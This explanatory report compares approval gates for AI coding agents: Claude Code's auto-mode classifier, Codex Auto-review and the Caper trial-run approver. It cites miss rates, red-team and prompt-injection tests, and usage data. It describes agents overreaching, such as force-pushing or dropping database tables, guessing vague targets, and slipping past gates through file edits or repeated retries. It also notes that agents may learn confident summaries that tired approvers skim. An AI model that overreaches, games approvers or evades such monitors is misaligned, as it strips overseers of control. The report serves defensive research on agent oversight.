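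The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could argue that a dangerous action is safe. It also removes tool outputs, such as the text of a web page, because instructions hidden there could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent if one appears to contain a prompt injection.

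This leaves the classifier without some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Even so, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when it received the explanations and outputs. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

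When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present.

By August 2026, Anthropic had added hard denials for actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. They cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a company can add its own denials. A user who wants such an action has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The classifier's main weakness in Anthropic's first tests was working out what the user had agreed to, and it no longer has to do that for these actions.

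### The first results

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its task and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

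With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous and that the classifier makes errors at the rates Anthropic measured for safe calls and overreaching actions:

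| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe calls blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous calls blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous calls allowed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The reasoning check prevents about 809 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous call. Five in six of the remaining blocks are mistakes, but most of these do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

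The false-block rate also affects how often auto mode needs a person. A session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 safe calls with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both steps. A company could still treat the filter's decision as final for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database, where one extra miss could do more harm than hundreds of false blocks.

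In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the vague request as permission for it. It makes a similar mistake when it treats the user's earlier approval of one such action as approval of the next. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

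Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without approvals, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. Its later experiment, in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### Requests that leave something out

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode on the kind of request that causes these misreadings (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the blast radius or the level of risk was not. The requests covered four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting a service. Claude Code's responses included 253 actions that changed something.

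Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. The classifier checked 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which tier 2 allows without a check.

Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the total numbers of dangerous and safe actions. Combined with the percentages above, they show where auto mode lost the dangerous ones:

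| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran under tier 2 without a check | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 51 dangerous file edits, or 36% of the total. Tier 2 is based on the assumption that a user can reverse an edit to a project file. But a project file can also control something outside the project. For example, removing a line from a list of stored software packages to keep may have the same effect as a delete command.

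This happened most when agents were clearing out old build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. The usual command-line tool wasn't available, so the agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. Agents might do this less often in a company where the tool works. Another language model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, and people checked its labels, so some of the "misses" could be actions whose results a user would have been happy with.

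In July, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, tested how often agents create this problem. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, they gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 versions of 69 tasks. They kept each task's environment and correct action the same and changed only the request, to make the intended action or target less clear or the possible damage larger. No approver was present, so the results show what a gate would have to catch.

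When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. They often asked a question or stopped instead of acting, so this happened in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Success rates fell most when the target was vague. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted had the right result and no unwanted effects. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects, the figure fell to 8.6%. In those cases, the agents usually picked a plausible candidate.

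Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An approval gate therefore can't rely on the agent to be more careful when a mistake could do more damage. The classifier in the April test did respond weakly to blast radius. According to the summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, it missed 94.4% of dangerous actions on single objects and 77.6% of those on broad groups.

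The July study used fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may guess less. Haiku ended 38% to 45% of its runs with a question to the user, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2%. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding tool.

Asking "which one?" also uses the user's attention better than asking them to approve a finished command. If the agent asks to delete job abc123 and that's the wrong job, the user has to notice the mistake. When the agent instead lists three jobs and asks which to delete, the user only has to know which one they meant.

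### Why the miss rates differ

Three tests of auto mode, each with a different kind of dangerous action, produced very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions after vague requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 showings of a clearly dangerous command | 11% |

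All three figures can be right. The August commands were obviously dangerous and nobody had asked for anything like them, so classifying them rarely depended on interpreting the user's wishes. In April, nearly every case depended on that interpretation, and over a third of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The March cases came from ordinary work, where some overreach is obvious and some is not.

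Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August. For example, it now receives a list of unsaved work before judging a command that could discard that work, and it checks whether code is being shared to a public or private destination. No one has published a repeat of the April test on the newer version, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from these changes.

A classifier's overall miss rate depends heavily on how many of the dangerous actions are ambiguous. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of obvious dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it misses 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 17% overall. If half are ambiguous, it misses about 41%. A company whose staff give short, vague instructions should therefore expect a higher miss rate than one whose staff name the exact file or job.

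### Judging what a command does

Some dangers don't appear in the command or the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs two recipes stored in a project file called the Makefile. The "clean" recipe deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and its entire history in another. An approver that receives only the request and the command has to give the same answer in both projects, so it will be wrong in one of them.

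In October 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed an approver called Caper that runs the command first and judges the results:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and holds back the output.
3. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report.
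4. A language model receives the user's task, the history, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In the second project, the report would list the deleted source files, which nobody had asked to remove.

Wu and colleagues ran Caper and auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first was the 682 tasks in SABER that need only typed commands. SABER consists of coding tasks in which carelessly carrying out a normal-looking request causes harm, such as leaking a password. For the second set, they took projects from the file-system study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and hid a harmful step inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of these 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request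 and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own system | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These harm rates differ from miss rates because an agent may avoid the danger by itself, as it did in about 80% of SABER tasks with no approver. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because the surrounding software is the same. In that comparison, Caper cut harm by about a third on SABER and by almost 90% on the hidden-harm tasks.

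Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules and instructions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Caper used the same model, so the comparison isolates the benefit of seeing a command's effects. Anthropic's own product, which uses an Anthropic model, might score differently. The researchers also corrected errors in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and auto mode's was 16.0%, so the correction doesn't explain Caper's lead.

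In one hidden-harm task, the user asks the agent to update a database with "make migrate", but the recipe also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had asked for exactly that. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the code, made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database.

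### Predicted and observed effects

A language model could also try to predict a command's effects by reading the files it uses, which would avoid running anything dangerous. Wu and colleagues compared this with Caper on the hidden-harm tasks, using the same approver each time:

| What the approver received | Tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The request, history and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
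| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as much as observation did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, which could be chance. But the approver with predictions still blocked three out of five safe twins because it couldn't verify the predictions, and few developers would keep using a gate that blocked so many harmless tools. When the tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, the approver blocked every safe twin.

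An approver that received only the command and the observed effects did better still, with harm in 1.0% of tasks and no false blocks. It didn't need the user's request in these tasks because the harm was always damage to a file that the request didn't mention, which is suspicious in almost any context. In ordinary work, users sometimes want files deleted, and an approver without the request can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

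The approver also has to be good enough to use the report of observed effects. With a weaker model, the report cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report seems to have led the weaker model to approve some harmful actions it would otherwise have blocked.

The timing of the decision also matters. Wu and colleagues tested a system that lets every command run, then shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets it undo them. Hidden harm remained in 36 of 102 tasks (35.3%), over four times Caper's rate. It remained in 3 of the 66 tasks where the agent undid something and 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. On SABER, this system did slightly worse than no approver, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

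### The costs and limits of a trial run

Caper is fairly quick and cheap to run. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, almost the same as for an approver without the report, and the trial run added about half a second when the approver allowed the command. Computing for the agent and approver together cost about 2 cents per SABER task.

Caper's larger drawback is unfinished work. It blocked at least one command in 79% of SABER tasks, compared with 49% for auto mode. Agents under Caper completed 48.6% of the tasks safely, while agents with no approver completed 57.4%. The agents under Caper more often declined the task or paused to ask the user, which is sometimes right on tasks designed to be dangerous. The 1.0% false-block rate comes only from the safe twins and may not hold for everyday coding.

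A trial run is also safe only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring the snapshot can't recall an email or a bank transfer, so Caper switches the network off and reports what the command tried to send. If the command needs an answer from an outside service, a company could supply a fake answer, but the real service might respond differently. The trading company therefore couldn't use Caper to see what happens when its agent pays €40,000.

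Caper observes only one run of a command. In its own sandbox, it keeps the results of that run, so an allowed command doesn't have to run again. But a program that behaves well in that run may do harm later, and a change that looks harmless may cause trouble only when another program uses it. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper works and adapted to it, for instance by spreading a harmful change over several commands. The results are therefore good evidence about accidents and ordinary hidden traps, but they can't show how well Caper would work against such an attacker.

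### Attacks designed to find misses

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode in a two-week trial. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the code and systems it was protecting.

Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unshared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

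The unshared attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones. If the miss rate on the unshared attacks also started at 12%, halving the misses and losing 2% of the catches would leave it at about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic studied. But Apollo didn't design the second set of attacks around the new version's weaknesses, as a determined attacker would.

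Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo built the attacks to find failures. The real rate could be higher or lower. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from its agent, but many of the misses in the April test involved an unclear request and no malice.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex Auto-review covers different actions from auto mode. Its reviewing model decides only on requests to leave the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

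| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the approver judges | Everything outside tiers 1 and 2 | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the approver receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
| Looking up missing facts | Receives some facts, such as unsaved work | Can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
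| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions again | Codex stops the current turn |

OpenAI's Auto-review sees tool outputs, unlike Anthropic's classifier. It could therefore learn from an earlier output that job abc123 belongs to the user, but instructions hidden in that output can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated attackers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI expects such systems to remain fallible. Neither company has published a test that changes only whether the approver sees tool outputs, while keeping the product and attacks the same. Anthropic did find that tool outputs and explanations together made its classifier worse.

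Auto mode and Codex also limit blocks differently. Auto mode counts blocks over a whole session, so a long enough session will reach the limit of 20 even if every block is a mistake. Codex counts only recent reviews, so occasional false blocks never accumulate. But a hijacked agent could keep trying indefinitely under Codex if fewer than one in five of its requests were refused and no three refusals came in a row.

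A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. Codex sends the action to the reviewer again with a note that the user approved it, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This approval is narrower than most standing permissions because it doesn't apply to similar actions later.

Auto-review leaves more actions unchecked than auto mode does. Codex could run the dangerous version of "make clean" inside the sandbox and delete the project's source code without a review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached the reviewer. But the sandbox blocks network access by default, so a hidden program can't easily send data out without a review.

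The published miss rates don't show which approver is better. Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach in April, while auto mode missed 17% of real ones in March. Artificial cases may be easier to catch, and the two sets may contain different kinds of action. Auto-review's results also depend on what counts as an attack. Its 0.7% miss rate for prompt injections covers only those that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The rate rises to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues also count destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

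One test did put both products through the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models with no approvals | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
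| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Most of the gap comes from the models. Claude resisted almost every attack with no approver, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review was used with a model that was easier to mislead, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often than with full access. The test is therefore better evidence of Auto-review's value as a gate than of auto mode's, even though the Claude setup was safer overall.

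The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its findings, and Anthropic notes that this version could change the results.

The companies now differ on whether to turn these approvers on by default. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans. OpenAI still suggests that most users start with approval requests in *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide. Desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it.

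## Usage records: what people do with approval requests at work

While Claude Code still asked for approval by default, its users almost always gave it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that they approved 93% of requests, and in August it reported 97%.

These rates don't show how many dangerous requests users catch. Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 in every 1,000. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of those refusals are of safe actions, such as a command that runs the wrong test. The dangerous request may or may not be among the 30. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of how often users catch dangerous requests.

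The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% means refusals fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have started proposing fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't give the sample or time period for either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

### Commands and plans

Users look much more closely at plans than at single commands. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent describes what it intends to do before starting, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. Anthropic added this mode because users sometimes tune out repeated requests.

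Plans are probably easier to judge than individual commands. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a Claude Code user recalls often not understanding what a command would do or why the agent wanted to run it. The user quickly grew annoyed by the requests and began giving blanket permission for common commands. A plan shows the purpose of the work, and a developer who dislikes the approach has a reason to object even if nothing in it is dangerous.

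The 39% therefore shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a harmful step. Approving a plan also doesn't mean anyone has checked its details. If the trading company's finance manager approves a plan to pay this month's invoices, nobody has yet checked the account numbers on them, so the company would still need a gate at each large payment.

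### How one reply becomes a standing permission

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off. About 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, describe how Claude Code turns such a reply into a rule:

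1. The agent proposes a command that no rule covers, so the user gets a request.
2. The user chooses to allow this kind of command always.
3. The reply carries an update that adds a new rule. The rule names a tool and can include a pattern, such as every command that uses curl, a program for sending and fetching data over the internet.
4. Claude Code saves the rule for the current session or in a settings file. Matching commands then run without a request.

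The pattern in an approval rule determines what the agent can do without asking again. Suppose an employee approves a curl command that downloads today's exchange rates. A rule that covers only that address does little harm, but one that covers every curl command would also let the agent upload the customer list. If the rule is saved in a settings file, it will still apply months later, after the employee has forgotten approving it.

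As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own standing permission for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

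Fei and colleagues also found that an outside service that answers approval requests can weaken the user's own restrictions, so a company should let such services decide individual requests but not change rules.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

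| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions run without a request | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

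The reasons for interrupting only partly support this view. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had enough help already (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, so the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. These users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

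The comparison is also between different people. The data on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved or because they had become complacent.

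The agent's own questions also provide some oversight. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and in the tests with vague requests, some agents usually guessed instead of asking.

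### Tiers that users set for themselves

Some experienced users keep manual approval for the actions that worry them most. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic's website:

- At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou had built a gate before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for coding but still checks each of the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before it goes out.
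- At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when a session can change live systems, and verifies each tool call by hand.
- At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

All three customers require a person's approval when an action affects other people or live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their accounts show that such tiers are workable, but not how many users adopt them.

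When software handles the routine decisions, few approval requests may reach the user. In Cursor, another coding tool, most actions run under fixed rules or in a sandbox and never reach the classifier. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and the agent can often find another way. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all.

### How many actions are irreversible

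The February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, a gate that required human approval only for irreversible actions would send 8 requests per 1,000 actions. An approver who can handle 25 requests before tiring, as in Turan's simulation, could cover about 3,100 actions. This is the strongest practical argument for grading permissions, since the approver could not realistically review all 3,100.

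However, Claude classified each call from its context, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. Because irreversible actions are so rare, small errors matter a great deal. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.8%. Claude could also have missed irreversible actions, as auto mode does when an edit to a project file destroys something elsewhere.

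Programming also made up nearly half of the calls in the sample. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task, and each edit counts separately. An agent that answers customers and pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. If the trading company's agent sent an email in every tenth action, at least 10% of its actions would be irreversible, and asking about all of them could tire its approvers. The company would need another tier to separate routine replies from risky ones.

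Claude also checked the calls for oversight and found some sign of human involvement in 73% of them. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% for the most complex, where a mistake would be harder to spot. People may be less involved in complex tasks because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

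### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in sessions with and without manual approval. It used Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

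Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

These percentages can't show that auto mode reduced harm, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode ones, so auto mode would have the worse record overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged.

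The two groups of users also chose their own settings. If many people, like Kunsman, return to manual approval for live systems, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however good the approvers are. But Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode, so an auto mode session may include more actions that could go wrong.

The grading could favour auto mode too. Its classifier most often fails by treating a vague request as permission. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would count those harmful actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to assign accounts to each setting at random and have people check a sample of all sessions.

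### Browser warnings

Web browsers have a longer record of people overriding security decisions. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what users did when Firefox or Chrome warned them about a dangerous site. The data cover 25.4 million warnings shown in May and June 2013 to people who had agreed to share usage statistics.

| Warning | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome |
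|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed the first two warnings, which were almost always correct. The third often appeared because a legitimate site had set up its security badly, and people ignored it far more often. Approval requests in Claude Code resemble the third warning because nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

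Akhawe and Felt considered several reasons why Chrome users ignored identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users:

- **Clicks:** Firefox users had to click three times to continue and Chrome users once. But 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third, and extra clicks didn't reduce the ignore rate for the other warnings. An additional "Are you sure?" at an approval gate would probably achieve little.
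- **Hard refusals:** Chrome didn't let users continue to some important sites, including Google and PayPal, if it couldn't verify them. These refusals left mostly less important sites in Chrome's figures and could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.
- **Appearance:** Firefox's warning showed a policeman and used the word "untrusted". Akhawe and Felt thought this contributed but wasn't the main cause.
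- **Saved exceptions:** Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

The last difference also affects how to read approval rates. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would record one ignored warning out of two (50%) and Chrome nine out of ten (90%). In Claude Code, standing permissions likewise remove routine commands from the count. The 97% covers only the remaining requests, so users allow an even larger share of all actions.

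In the browser data, the same kind of warning had very different results in different products. The data don't isolate the effect of design, because Firefox and Chrome also had different users, and the Firefox figure for identity warnings comes from only 10,976 warnings in pre-release versions.

### Drug alerts with and without tiers

Hospitals provide a more direct test of graduated gates. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another one the patient takes, the ordering software shows an alert. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect these interactions. Only one of them presented its alerts in tiers by severity.

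AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a slide from a conference talk, compares drug-drug interaction (DDI) alerts at two hospitals. The first hospital used three tiers, and the most severe alerts were hard stops that prevented the doctor from continuing with the order. The second made every alert interrupt the doctor in the same way.

The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005. An alert counts as accepted if the doctor complied with it.

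| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate resulted from the hard stop and doesn't measure doctors' attention. It also had little effect on the total. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009), the most severe alerts made up 0.2% of all alerts, or about 64 at the tiered hospital. If doctors there had accepted 34% of them, as in the other hospital, about 42 additional dangerous orders would have gone ahead.

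The moderate alerts are better evidence about attention, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Acceptance was almost three times as high at the tiered hospital. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, the next slide from the talk, suggests that doctors there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but the researchers compared only two hospitals and didn't assign the systems at random, so differences in staff, patients or other software could explain part of the gap.

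Patient Safety Solutions gives a conflicting account in which alerts at the untiered hospital didn't interrupt doctors at all. If that were right, the result would show the value of interrupting people, not of interrupting them less. The slide is more reliable because it comes from a talk on the study itself.

With those reservations, this is the best evidence from real work that grading helps. It covers a full year of doctors treating patients, whereas Yan's experiment, which found no benefit from sending people fewer requests, lasted only minutes. But even in the tiered hospital, doctors overrode 71% of moderate alerts, and the study didn't measure whether patients came to less harm.

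Tiers also depend on accurate labels. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had labelled very severe between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software often lacked facts about the patient, and one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of the alerts.

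If that hospital had turned these alerts into hard stops, it would have blocked about 34,000 orders that doctors had decided to continue. At the pharmacists' rate, about 30 of those orders would have been acceptable for every one that needed a change. A company should therefore check a sample of the actions in its top tier before it starts refusing them automatically.

### Approving each step or being able to intervene

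Anthropic concludes from its February study that good oversight depends on people being able to see what an agent is doing and intervene when necessary, and doesn't require them to approve every action. It therefore opposes laws requiring such approval, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

How much people can intervene while an agent works depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that browser agents offer few chances to do so. Only five of the 30 had a mode for watching critical actions as they happen. Speed also makes intervention difficult. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a payment can leave the account before anyone reaches the stop button, so large payments still need approval in advance.

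Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An overseer has to follow a fast stream of plans and tool calls while trying to get work done. As the agent takes over more of that work, the overseer gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more of the work.

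Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has even less reason to look closely.

They propose many remedies, three of which apply directly to approval gates:

- **Planted errors:** The company inserts known mistakes into the agent's output. An approver who misses them takes a break, changes task or gets more training.
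- **Shifts:** Several people share the supervision of long or high-stakes tasks, so that each can rest.
- **Role separation:** The person who approves an action must not be someone who benefits from its approval.

Role separation is the easiest to justify, since banks already use it for payments, but a developer working alone can't do it. Planted errors can make approvers look more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees' performance.

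Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They also don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because a tired person won't study an explanation and the explanation may be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for some steps in their argument than for others. Vance and colleagues' experiments support the claim that attention falls with repetition. The claim that overseers lose their skills rests mainly on evidence from other kinds of automation, what users say about themselves, and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested their remedies on people who supervise agents.

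Both sides want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together, and Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also look beyond approval to auditing, live monitoring and steering. The two sides disagree about whether someone who has mostly watched for a year can still intervene effectively. Anthropic's records show that experienced users interrupt more, but not that they interrupt at the right moments. A company could test this by planting errors in sessions that run without approval and comparing how many its new and experienced staff catch.

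### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

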